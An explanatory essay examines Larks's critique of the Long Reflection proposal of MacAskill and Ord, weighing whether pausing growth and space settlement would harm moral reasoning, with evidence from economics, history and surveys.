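# Larks's Critique of the Long Reflection as a Great Stagnation

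## The Long Reflection and the argument against it in outline

The Long Reflection is a proposed period, beginning once the risk of human extinction is very low, in which people would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The usual example of such a choice is settling other star systems. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, developed the idea within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. MacAskill described it in interviews in 2018 and in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord discussed it briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival.

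On 1 September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Larks posted an objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Larks argued that the restrictions a Long Reflection implies could make people worse at moral reasoning, which would defeat its purpose, and that reflection should instead continue alongside economic growth and expansion into space.

### The proposal

Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases, which he calls "Reaching Existential Security", "The Long Reflection" and "Achieving Our Potential" (quoted by the Forum contributor MichaelA, 2020, in *What is existential security?*).

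Existential security is a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is very low and stays low. Staying low is the demanding part, and Ord shows why with some arithmetic. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. Suppose instead that the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on. The chance of surviving every century, however many there were, would then be

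(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905

One of the lengths MacAskill has suggested for the reflection is 10,000 years. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1% per century, a civilisation's chance of getting through those hundred centuries would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%, so it would probably meet with catastrophe before it finished reflecting.

Ord writes in chapter 7 that once humanity achieved security, it would have "room to breathe" and could take its time choosing a future. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes the passage, from pages 191 and 192. The ultimate aim is "a final answer" about the best kind of future. If moral claims can be true, this means the true answer. If they can't, Ord would settle for the view people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection or, if convergence is impossible, the best conciliation between the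 remaining views. In an endnote, he considers deals in which rival worldviews divide the galaxies between them.

The last phase is acting on the answer, though Ord allows some of this to start before the thinking is complete. He asks only that people be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at before "each bold and potentially irreversible action" (quoted in a comment by MichaelA, *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). MichaelA reads this as letting people go on doing anything minor, and anything they were already very confident was good.

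MacAskill's argument for waiting starts from the history of moral error. In a January 2018 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, but thought slavery justified because some people could not have good things in life without it. That September, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), he added the subjugation of women and discrimination by race and sexuality, and said people today should presume that they hold similar prejudices. If they do, a civilisation that settles the galaxy with its present values will probably take some terrible moral mistake with it. In its show notes, 80,000 Hours warned against acting "lest we spread our errors far and wide".

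Even a mistake less glaring than slavery could be serious. MacAskill compared two similar moral theories: preference utilitarianism, on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, and hedonistic utilitarianism, on which we should maximise good experiences. At present they have much the same practical implications, because what improves people's experience is generally also what they want. But MacAskill told the Future of Life Institute that once technology removes the practical limits, the best arrangement of the world could be very different under the two theories. A philosophical error that does almost no harm now could then prevent us from achieving most of the future's potential value.

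MacAskill acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that a moral philosopher sounds self-serving when calling moral philosophy incredibly important. But he thought the conclusion followed for anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and believes that moral philosophy can make at least some progress. Larks does not reject either premise, and the dispute is about the conditions under which that progress would have to happen.

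Estimates of how long the Long Reflection would take are guesses, and they differ by a factor of a thousand or more. In a note to chapter 7, Ord writes that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" before major irreversible changes, and longer still on a project like settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. MacAskill, speaking to 80,000 Hours, imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. Eight months later he told the Future of Life Institute that "perhaps it's a period of a million years or something". The Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Long reflection*, gives another estimate, "perhaps tens of thousands of years", from a 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. MacAskill defends figures of this size as a small share of humanity's future, which may last billions of years. 10,000 years is one part in 100,000 of a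 single billion, and he likened it to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. The absolute length matters more for Larks's argument, because if the restrictions do damage people's reasoning, the damage would have much longer to build up in 10,000 years than in three centuries.

Two other statements from these years affect how much of a "stagnation" the period would be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill said that it would start from "a position of far greater technological power than we have now", with vast intelligence and an excellent empirical understanding of the world. A pause at that point would not hold anyone at 2018 living standards, but it could still be a pause, and Larks worries about what happens to people's thinking when growth stops, however rich they are. Ord wrote in his note that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", which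 bears on whether growth would stop at all. He compared the period to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran over several centuries and many fields.

Neither man described an institution that would run the process. MacAskill suggested that AI systems might do moral philosophy and supply arguments while people, at least at first, still made the judgements about right and wrong. He said that much work remained on how the process would work. He thought such an orderly sequence was "very unlikely", but said people could raise the odds.

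### What MacAskill's book adds

Pages 98 to 102 of *What We Owe the Future* describe more concretely how a reflecting society would behave, and Larks quotes from them throughout. The economist Robin Hanson quotes some of the same sentences at greater length in his review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

MacAskill worries about value lock-in, in which one set of values controls the future permanently or for a very long time. He thinks unregulated competition between cultures could cause this, because the ideologies that built up the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others. He therefore wants a world that keeps experimenting, with more cultural and intellectual diversity and fairly free migration, since people who move from one society to another give at least some evidence that the second is better for them. He wants societies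 to discourage lying, bullshitting and brainwashing, especially by people in political office, and to protect the kinds of free speech that let better ideas spread. To keep any one culture from conquering the rest, he suggests possible international norms or laws against a single country growing too populous, though Larks thinks this limit would stop the migration MacAskill favours. Humanity would also spend many centuries making sure before it took irreversible actions. MacAskill concedes that such rules are themselves a small lock-in, accepted to prevent a larger one, and calls this the "lock-in paradox".

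MacAskill also warns that a society is not morally superior to another just because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. Larks ends the quotation there and infers that fertility, growth and military strength "seem not to be valued". In the next sentence, which Hanson quotes, MacAskill names reason, reflection and empathy as the most important ways to improve moral views.

Larks's version of the sentence about delay is also shortened, with an ellipsis between "many centuries" and "spreading across the stars". In the longer version, the delay applies to irreversible actions in general, and MacAskill's first example is locking in values. Postponing space settlement is thus one application of a wider rule. None of these sentences rules out growth on Earth.

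### Larks's post

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, presents the piece as a red-team exercise. The term comes from military and security planning, where a red team plays the enemy in order to find the holes in a plan. Larks takes a plausible way of carrying out the proposal badly, perhaps against its authors' intentions, and asks what would go wrong. The post grants at the outset that a "steelman", meaning the strongest restatement of the idea, might escape the criticism. It also grants that the proposal may not strictly prohibit growth. Larks's claim is that harsh anti-growth attitudes are "a natural interpretation" of it, and one that future generations might adopt if nobody pushed back. (Ord has since explained that he never meant the idea as a very exact proposal, according to the 2026 essay *For A Deep Reflection*.)

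The post quotes only MacAskill's descriptions of the proposal, so it omits Ord's remark that most progress would continue. Besides the book, Larks quotes one long passage from the 80,000 Hours interview. In it, MacAskill speaks of tens of thousands of years in which to "not really do anything with respect to moving to the stars" and "instead just to engage in this research project". This does sound like a halt, and a reader who knew only these words could fairly interpret the proposal as Larks does.

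The argument itself can be set out in five steps:

1. A Long Reflection would restrict economic growth, competition between societies and expansion into space.
2. Those pressures reward people and groups for thinking accurately.
3. Without them, persuasive but false ideas would spread more easily, and so would moral claims that serve the people who make them.
4. The safeguards MacAskill proposes, chiefly the discouragement of deception and free movement between societies, would not make up for this.
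5. So reflection should run alongside growth and settlement, and should not have to come before them.

Step 2 seems at first to be about practical knowledge. People suffer in war and commerce for misjudging the physical world or their customers, but not obviously for mistakes in ethics. Larks anticipates this objection and replies mainly that practical problems train habits of careful thought, which people can then use in moral philosophy.

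Step 3 involves two separate mechanisms. The first concerns memes in Richard Dawkins's sense, ideas that spread from person to person, change, and compete with other ideas. Some memes spread because they help the people who hold them survive and prosper, and others because they are fun to believe, make the believer look good, or stigmatise people who disagree. Larks expects the second kind to become more common once survival and prosperity depend less on getting things right. The other mechanism is economic. Without growth, society becomes close to zero-sum, so that one party can gain only what another loses. People then put their effort into political manoeuvring over a fixed stock of resources, and use moral argument to claim a larger share. The two mechanisms are in slight tension, because Larks attributes the problem with memes to too little competition, while the zero-sum society has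 plenty of competition, all of the wrong kind. Both can operate, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and the economic mechanism could work even if step 2 were false.

Step 5 does not follow from steps 1 to 4 alone. If sound, those steps show that a restricted society would reason worse than its planners hoped, but not that it would do worse than a society that settled other star systems while still making up its mind, because settlement is among the choices that the reflection was supposed to precede. Some loss in the quality of reasoning might be acceptable if it avoided an irreversible mistake. Larks agrees that a lot of effort to avoid moral mistakes "makes a lot of sense" and says only that it "seems likely" that reflection and expansion should be simultaneous. Larks does not weigh the risk of worse reasoning against the risk of an irreversible mistake.

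Larks does not argue that whoever controlled the reflection would use it to entrench themselves. The post raises the "odious question" of how anyone could enforce a population limit without atrocities, but sets it aside because its subject is whether the reflection would produce the promised moral progress, not what harm imposing it would do. Hanson makes the entrenchment objection, arguing that a central power strong enough to promote a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, could itself bring about the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

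## Whether a Long Reflection would halt growth

Larks bases the first premise, that a Long Reflection would restrict growth, partly on MacAskill's remark that a faster-growing economy does not make a society morally superior. Larks also bases it on the delay to space settlement, presuming that this would eventually cause resource shortages.

MacAskill's remark about moral superiority does not support this premise. He was discussing what counts as evidence that one society is better than another, and he accepts migration as evidence but not growth. This does not imply that growth should stop, and a society could grow by 3% a year throughout a Long Reflection without contradicting him.

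Another of MacAskill's sentences would support Larks's argument better. His rule against one culture conquering the rest covers "economic or military domination", which implies some restraint on growth, because small differences in growth rates compound. If one country grows by 3% a year and its rivals by 2%, its economy will become about seven times larger relative to theirs over 200 years. Somebody would then have to hold the leader back or help the others catch up. The world economy as a whole could still grow under such a rule.

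MacAskill also gave a chapter of the same book to the dangers of stagnation. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) traces his worry to innovations becoming harder to find and people having fewer children as countries grow richer. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill adopts the estimate that each doubling of output per person requires a fourfold increase in research effort. He also writes there that the risk during stagnation is "purely additive", because once growth resumes, people still have to survive all the dangers from new technology that they would have faced anyway.

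Hostile critics of MacAskill's book fault it for valuing growth too much, whereas Larks fears that a Long Reflection would halt growth. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* says MacAskill sees technological stagnation as "a terrifying prospect", and *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, an essay on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, calls the book "growth-manic".

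But the chapter does not quite refute Larks. Its point about additive risk applies to a society still in danger, whereas the Long Reflection is supposed to begin after existential security has been achieved. Stagnation then would add very little risk, so a reader could agree with MacAskill about stagnation today and still favour pausing growth later.

### How long growth could last around one star

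Larks is right that a civilisation confined to one star must eventually run short of resources. Energy gives a rough idea of when, though neither Larks nor MacAskill does this sum. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. According to What We Owe The Future, sunlight reaches Earth at 1.3 × 10¹⁷ watts, and the Sun's whole output is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the time it would take to match the Sun's output is

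ln(4 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1.02) ≈ 1,550 years

So a ban on interstellar travel might not limit growth for about fifteen centuries. Growth on Earth alone would reach its limits much sooner. After about 440 years, energy use would equal all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and the waste heat would become unbearable before then. People would have to move industry into space, but MacAskill's sentence about delay refers to "the stars" and does not rule out building within the solar system. The economy could also keep growing for longer than these figures suggest if people learned to get more value from each unit of energy.

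Settling other stars would not postpone the limit for long. Even if a civilisation could use all of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars at once, 2% growth would exhaust them in about another 1,300 years. It could not do so, because the galaxy is at least 100,000 light years across. Over 10,000 years, 2% growth would multiply energy use by about 10⁸⁶, which no expansion limited by the speed of light could sustain. MacAskill makes this point generally in *What We Owe the Future*, writing that the modern rate of change "can only continue for thousands of years". His notes credit the argument to Hanson and to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

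The effect of the ban therefore depends on how long the reflection lasts. Staying in the solar system need not reduce growth during a reflection of three centuries. Over 10,000 years, growth at modern rates ends with or without a reflection. The ban makes the most difference for a reflection of around two thousand years.

Growth could also slow without stopping. MacAskill estimates that growth was around 0.1% a year in the agricultural era. At that rate, output would still multiply about 22,000 times over 10,000 years, but it would rise by only 7% in a 70-year lifetime. Larks thinks people should experience advancement within their own lives, and by that standard a society growing this slowly would be stagnant. Any civilisation that lasts long enough will probably end up growing this slowly, including one that settles the galaxy.

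### Hanson's objection

A year before Larks, Hanson (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, by an argument that does not depend on space settlement. Hanson argued that irreversible change is quite common. Many small local choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they can add up to changes so broad and deep that reversing them would be enormously difficult. The spread of the motor car fits this description, since nobody chose it for the whole world and it would now be very hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take global coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than that needed to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks it would deserve the name "world government".

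This leads to his worry that the regime would become entrenched. People would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and it could continue forever. The group would not have to be power-hungry, because in philosophy there are always some people who sincerely believe the discussion is unfinished.

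Hanson allows that the world might slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think longer about especially important actions. He objects to preventing all change that is irreversible in practice for many centuries.

When someone posted excerpts from Hanson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter agreed that a Long Reflection sounded "rather dystopian" but thought the alternatives were worse, such as AI destroying humanity or economic pressure driving the values of emulated human brains far from ours. The commenter also observed that societies hardly changed for most of human history, so people may be well adapted to a static one. Hanson replied that he would prefer even an unconstrained "Age of Em", his name for an economy of emulated brains, to an eternal reflection. They disagree partly about what a good future would contain, which forecasts can't settle.

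Another commenter objected to the comparison because, if humanity has already dealt with hostile AI by the time the reflection starts, skipping the reflection would not lead to extinction by AI. That removes the most frightening alternative, though drifting values and hasty settlement remain.

The reply assumes that people can finish dealing with the risks first. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubted that anyone could eliminate existential risks before making consequential decisions. The Forum's entry *Long reflection* adds that these are "precisely the decisions meant to be made during the long reflection". If reducing the risks and reflecting do overlap in this way, the restrictions would have to start while humanity was still in danger, and MacAskill's own argument against stagnation would apply to them.

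A third commenter tried to narrow the rule by suggesting that a Long Reflection could allow changes that were very hard to undo, as long as undoing them remained possible in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much difficulty we are willing to accept, and that if we accept enough, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. This is a problem for any general rule against irreversible choices, because it would interfere with ordinary life if it banned changes that were only slightly hard to undo, and permit almost everything if the threshold were very high.

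### What Ord would delay

Ord avoids the general rule. He set out his view in a 2026 reply to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI. Dai had argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful technologies, and that a lack of time to think is not the main problem. Ord largely agreed. When Dai asked whether the Long Reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains), Ord said he had envisaged it coming before, and thought MacAskill had too.

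In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord explained that people would delay technologies and choices that might be existentially dangerous, such as superintelligence and "a diaspora of humanity throughout the galaxy". They would wait until they were sure the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or concluded that the risk was unavoidable, and could then adopt whatever they judged worthwhile. He wrote that neither he nor MacAskill had ever proposed banning all new technology until someone proved it safe or the reflection ended. He called that proposal "a straw man" and named Hanson as someone who argues against it. He did not mention Larks, but the reply also counts against Larks's first premise. Ord also wants science to advance during the period, so that people learn what is achievable before they choose.

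He also opposes giving the reflection a formal structure. Philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have improved morality over thousands of years without one, and he wants that messy process to continue. He thinks attempts to formalise it could make humanity more likely to get stuck.

Ord's complaint that Hanson attacked a straw man is mostly fair. Hanson described a world that allowed "only the changes required to support philosophical discussions", and Ord had already written in 2020 that progress in most areas would continue. But Hanson's point about small changes still holds. If most irreversible change comes from ordinary choices adding up, delaying a few spectacular technologies will not prevent most of it. Ord expects dangerous traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them. On Hanson's estimate of "a few decades", they might not have very long.

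Delaying superintelligence could also slow growth far more than staying away from other stars would. Under the estimate that MacAskill adopts, keeping output per person growing by 2% a year for 200 years would require about 2,750 times as much research effort. A shrinking human population could not supply that, but AI systems doing research might. MacAskill remarks in his notes on stagnation that "if we had AGI, we wouldn't be stagnating". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Ord would delay superintelligence for a very long time, ideally thousands of years.

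He would not delay all AI. He wants people to develop "lots of narrower and safer tools" and compares them to Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. Another commenter on Dai's post imagined stopping at the level of AI available in 2031 and continuing to apply it, which might cure cancer and raise the whole world to an American middle-class standard of living. That would be a lot of growth, but it could end once people had found most of the uses for the existing systems. How long it lasted would depend on how much research the permitted tools could do. This limit on AI is probably the best argument for Larks's premise, but Larks never discusses it in the post.

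### Who would decide what counts as radical

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future. They consider three possibilities for what a Long Reflection would mean in practice.

A Long Reflection might mean blocking economic growth. Goldstein and Salib write that at 3% growth a year, output would be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years (the figure is nearer 370). People could not spend those 200 years preparing for such a change unless they first prevented it. Goldstein and Salib also ask whether the plan would require bans on space colonisation and AI development.

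A Long Reflection might instead mean that people keep arguing about values and revising their conclusions, as liberal societies already do. Growth could then continue, but Goldstein and Salib are unsure what new process the proponents are suggesting.

Finally, society could hand the reflection to a superintelligence, which might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. That would hardly interrupt growth, but people might find the verdict alien. Forcing them to obey it would be illiberal. The AI could instead argue its case without special powers, but it might persuade few people. Ord's timing excludes this option because the reflection would happen before anyone had built a superintelligence.

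Ord mostly describes the reflection that liberal societies already carry on, and his proposal adds a delay on certain technologies. The argument from 360-fold growth largely doesn't apply to his version, because he does not object to large changes as such. But he wants to hold back both superintelligence and galactic settlement, so he would answer yes, at least in part, to the question about bans. Goldstein and Salib would prefer to allocate property rights in space and let people trade them.

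Ord's two examples are also easy ones. In response to Hanson, a commenter on the Forum raised the harder case of scientists being able to learn how to stop ageing within a century. This might well be an irreversible change. Nevertheless, the commenter thought it unrealistic to fund Alzheimer's research while forbidding, for millennia, anything that extended life beyond 120 years. Ord's test depends on how dangerous a technology is to humanity's future, and people would disagree about that here. They would also have strong reasons to call their own projects ordinary and their rivals' radical. Larks expects such self-serving moral arguments in a stagnant society, but a dispute over which technologies to delay could also produce them in a growing one.

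Ord prefers no formal structure for the thinking, but somebody would still have to stop everyone in the world from building superintelligence, possibly for thousands of years, and Ord does not say who. By Hanson's own comparison, this should take less power than preventing all irreversible change, because it targets a few exceptional dangers. But if the enforcers also judged when the risk had fallen far enough, they would hold a veto like the one Hanson fears, though over fewer decisions. Growth would make their job harder. After two centuries at 3% a year, a project that would take 1% of world output today would take less than 0.003% of it. Many more governments and companies could then afford to break the ban, so the enforcers would have a reason to want slower growth.

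## Whether moral reasoning needs competition and growth

Larks expects that people would think less well if a Long Reflection held back growth and rivalry between societies, because those pressures reward accurate beliefs. A tribe that becomes too self-destructive can no longer hunt. War favoured groups that understood the world over groups that turned inwards, and in peacetime commerce rewards firms that know how things work and what their customers want. Larks writes that the world "provides information, it incentivises rationally using that information", and it selects against people who don't use it.

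During a Long Reflection, people would still get information about their mistakes, since bridges would still fall down if engineers miscalculated and Ord wants science to advance throughout. The incentives could remain too, because a society that wanted good thinking could pay for it. The restrictions would mainly weaken selection, the process by which groups with badly mistaken beliefs lose wars, go bankrupt or die out.

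Larks raises the obvious objection that a description of how the world is cannot by itself establish how it ought to be, which philosophers call the is–ought gap. Merchants lose money when they misjudge the demand for cloth, but they may not lose any when they are wrong about slavery.

In one reply, Larks suggests that some moral truths may be closely entangled with facts. Our views on the value of autonomy or love depend on what we know about giving people choices, or about living in loving relationships. Larks concedes that only some theories of ethics allow this. Even if it is true, it shows that moral thinkers need experience of life, not growth or war. People in a static economy would still marry, quarrel and bring up children. Two years earlier, Stocker had similarly doubted that people can do moral philosophy in something like a vacuum. That is a good objection to 10 billion people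 doing nothing but philosophy for 10,000 years, but a much weaker one to Ord's version, in which ordinary life goes on.

Larks's preferred reply is that practical work teaches habits of careful thought, such as following chains of logic and staying open to new arguments. People probably do carry these habits over to moral philosophy to some extent, but psychologists have mostly found that training in one subject does little for a person's thinking in distant ones. Aristotle dissected animals and founded formal logic, and he still defended slavery. Larks also argues that engineering raises the status of logical thinking across a society, even if the engineers never do any philosophy. This is harder to test, and it counts only against a reflection that gave up engineering. A society that merely postponed superintelligence and starships would still need plenty of engineers.

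### How bad ideas could win

The argument about memes does not depend on habits. With little war, a cap on population and no settlement of space, ideas would spread less by helping their believers survive and have children, who tend to inherit their parents' ideas. Larks accepts that people would still choose some ideas by weighing the arguments, and counts this in the proposal's favour. But he fears that irrational influences such as fun, status, stigma and the chance to join others in demanding resources would dominate.

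A toy model with invented numbers shows what this prediction depends on. Take a true belief and a false rival, and suppose that in each generation the ratio of true believers to false believers is multiplied by

1 + s + d − a

Here s is the true belief's advantage from helping people survive and prosper, d is its advantage from deliberate choice, and a is the false belief's advantage from being fun, flattering or socially safe. If s is 3%, d is 2% and a is 4%, the true belief gains on its rival by 1% a generation. If s then falls to zero, it loses 2% a generation. If people were evenly split at that point, 44% would still hold the true belief after 300 years, and about one in 3,000 would after 10,000 years.

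But a Long Reflection is meant to raise d. In this example, the true belief would gain ground even without s if d rose from 2% to above 4%, and a d of 5% would make up for the loss of s. Larks gives little reason to think that a society devoted to careful thought could not raise d that much.

It isn't clear that s is positive for moral beliefs. The belief that everyone should have a large family tends to spread through births whether or not it is true, and the belief that enemies deserve no mercy may help an army win. For beliefs like these, weaker selection would make the true ones more likely to prevail.

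Selection may also be weak already. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, observes that many practices survive today despite seeming to put countries at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. This is partly because technology changes too fast for what works best at one level of technology to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. If technology stopped advancing, the most competitive practices might have time to spread. On this account, stagnation alone would strengthen the selection pressures that Larks wants to keep. They would weaken only if somebody also suppressed competition, through population limits and an end to war, so Larks's argument about memes depends on that part of the proposal.

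### Universities and mathematics

Larks's main example is the rise of "woke" ideas, which the post describes as largely not aimed at truth and much more entrenched in universities than in private business. Firms can see from their profits and losses when they are wrong, and most employers care far more about what their staff produce than what they believe. An academic's career depends on the opinion of peers, who face little or no penalty for bias in hiring, publication or promotion.

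Larks offers no data for the comparison. It also assumes that the ideas are mistaken, and a reader who accepts some of them could take the same pattern as a sign that universities are ahead of business. A fair test would need beliefs that can be scored as true or false without settling the political argument. It would also need to follow the same people as they moved between universities and businesses, because the two attract different people. Another test could compare firms with each other. If profit and loss correct mistaken beliefs, protected monopolies should resemble universities more than firms in competitive markets do.

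Mathematics is an awkward case for this explanation. Mathematicians work in the same universities, and their careers depend just as much on the opinion of their peers, yet their standards of proof are extremely high. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a colleague checking the manuscript found a gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it. The colleague found the mistake without the kind of external test that a war or a bankruptcy provides. Mathematicians do compete for jobs, prizes and the credit for being first, but they can check each other's work, so a false proof usually doesn't benefit its author for long.

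This suggests that checkable results matter more than competition itself. That is only partly reassuring for a Long Reflection, because moral philosophy is much harder to check. Philosophers can show that an argument is invalid or that a set of principles is inconsistent, but they have no agreed way of testing the premises. Larks could fairly say that fashion and stigma will do the most damage there. But competition would test those premises only if winning depended on being morally right.

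### Japan and the slave trade

The post's historical example is Japan under *sakoku*, the Tokugawa shoguns' policy of restricting foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s. In one sentence, Larks says that Japan did not "to my knowledge" use its seclusion to produce any great advance.

This is too harsh. The mathematician Seki Takakazu worked with determinants, a tool for solving systems of equations, in 1683, ten years before Leibniz described them in a letter. Seki's posthumous book of 1712 contained the Bernoulli numbers a year before Jacob Bernoulli's own book came out. In 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient's breast cancer under general anaesthesia, about forty years before surgeons in Boston began using ether. Merchants in Osaka traded rice futures on an exchange that the shogunate authorised in 1730, which historians often call the first organised futures market.

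Even so, Japan produced nothing like Newton's physics or the steam engine. Its population hardly grew between the 1720s and the 1840s, and it could not resist the American warships that arrived in 1853. Some of its medical progress depended on its remaining contact with foreigners. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku took a Dutch anatomy book to a dissection and saw that its drawings matched the body, while the Chinese texts he had learned from did not. He corrected the error through observation rather than competition, but he needed a foreign book to know what to look for. A reflection that covered the whole world would have no outsiders to learn from, which is a good reason for MacAskill to want so much diversity within it.

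None of this is much evidence about moral reasoning. Japan abolished the legal status of outcast only in 1871, after it had reopened, which fits Larks's view. But the new government was changing much else at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the abolition to foreign competition in particular. The shoguns also censored books and banned Christianity, whereas MacAskill wants a reflecting society to protect free speech. Tokugawa Japan is therefore evidence more about seclusion under an authoritarian government than about his proposal.

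Atlantic slavery is a harder case for Larks. Traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships over three and a half centuries, and economic historians generally agree that slavery was still profitable for owners in the American South just before the Civil War. Planters lost money if they misjudged the price of cotton, but not for believing that slavery was just, and a planter who freed his workers would have been at a disadvantage against his neighbours. Slaveholders also had the money and the motive to support writers and preachers who defended slavery. The kind of self-serving moral argument that Larks expects from stagnation therefore flourished in a growing economy.

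In Larks's favour, one of the most powerful abolition movements arose in Britain, then among the world's most commercial countries, and growth may have helped by creating a larger public with the time and education to care. Competition and growth were evidently compatible with moral progress. But the campaigners succeeded by persuading people to give up a trade that was still profitable when Parliament banned it in 1807. In terms of the toy model, deliberate choice won even though the immediate rewards favoured continuing the trade.

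### Zero-sum politics

Larks's economic argument is that without growth, most people stop advancing over their lives, output no longer determines reward, and society becomes "essentially zero sum". The political struggle that follows selects for moral propaganda by writers who decided in advance to conclude that they deserve more.

An economy that doesn't grow isn't strictly zero-sum, because people still gain from trade. A baker and a customer both benefit from every loaf sold, and total output would fall if they stopped trading. People can also advance during their lives if the old earn more than the young. If everyone earned £30,000 at 25 and £60,000 at 55, each person's pay would double while the average stayed the same. But a static economy can't make each generation richer than the last. Whether people's rewards depend on their output is determined by how a society arranges property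 and pay, and that link can fail in a growing economy too.

People might still come to see the world as zero-sum if the economy stopped growing, and there is some good evidence that they do. For *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 US residents whether some people's gains come at others' expense between citizens and non-citizens, trading countries, ethnic groups and income classes. Younger Americans, who grew up during slower growth, scored higher on an index that combined the answers. The income of the poorer half of the population grew by between 12% and 88% a decade before 1970, and has changed by between −5% and 14% a decade since then.

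Data from a single country can't show whether youth or slow growth explains this, so Chinoy and colleagues also used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries and includes one question about zero-sum beliefs. They compared respondents by how fast their country's output per person had grown during their first 20 years, adjusting for age, sex, year of birth, country and survey wave. Across 91,029 people, annual growth that was three percentage points slower was associated with a zero-sum score about 0.011 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 0.005 to 0.017. For a rough comparison, immigrants average 0.47 on the separate American index and people without recent immigrant ancestors average 0.52, a gap more than four times as large.

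The effect therefore seems real but small, and it concerns what people believe, not how well they reason. There is also some evidence against Larks's claim that zero-sum beliefs lead to self-serving moral arguments. Chinoy and colleagues find that zero-sum thinking helps explain why young and urban Americans tend to support redistribution that would cost them money, while many older, rural and white Americans oppose redistribution that would benefit them.

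Chinoy and colleagues also found that Americans whose families had risen in the income ranking since their parents' or grandparents' time were less zero-sum in their thinking, but those whose families had fallen were not clearly more zero-sum. If this reflects cause and effect, a static society could soften the effects of stagnation if families often changed places, because this could reduce zero-sum thinking overall even though every rise in rank means a fall for someone else. This is only a possibility, since Chinoy and colleagues don't know why the asymmetry exists.

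The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The moral consequences of economic growth* that rising incomes make a society more open and democratic. He compares periods of rising living standards with periods of stagnation in the large Western democracies, particularly the United States since the Civil War. His examples of retreat from openness in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society* include the Jim Crow laws and anti-immigrant agitation of the 1880s and 1890s, the revived Ku Klux Klan and discriminatory immigration laws of the 1920s, and the militia movement of the 1980s and early 1990s. These outcomes are closer to moral progress than survey answers are. But the argument rests on only a few episodes, and Friedman acknowledges a major exception in the depression of the 1930s, when American society became more open. The 1920s are also an odd fit, since total US output grew quickly for most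 of that decade.

Neither body of evidence covers a society that has stayed rich for centuries without growing. The Americans Friedman studied had seen growth and expected more, so some of their anger may have been disappointment, which their great-grandchildren would not have felt if growth had never returned. But long experience of stagnation does not seem to cure zero-sum thinking. Chinoy and colleagues take the idea from the anthropologist George Foster, who found it in rural Mexico in the 1960s and thought it common in societies where land and other goods are limited. The people Foster studied were poor, though, and losing a field could be a disaster. People in a society without poverty might not struggle as hard over a small loss of status. Modern Japan is perhaps the nearest case. Its output per person has grown by an average of less than 1% a year since the early 1990s, and it has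 remained a peaceful democracy. But that is only about three decades, and its economy still grew.

### What competition does to values

Lukas Gloor, commenting a few days after Larks's post appeared, agreed with much of it but was less sure which way the effects would go. He had written about "reflection procedures", in which a person or a whole society pauses to think about values for a long time. Any such procedure changes how people reflect, so somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable. He quoted Wei Dai's remark that human deliberation is at present "strongly tied up with a kind of resource gathering and competition". People argue partly to show that they are clever, loyal or rich, and without that motive they might think more carefully and honestly. But competition might also be a safeguard against values that people could never bring themselves to act on in everyday life. Without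 it, their values could become more idiosyncratic and extreme.

Gloor's safeguard differs from the one Larks has in mind. Gloor's filters out values that people can't live by, which might include a true morality if it were demanding enough.

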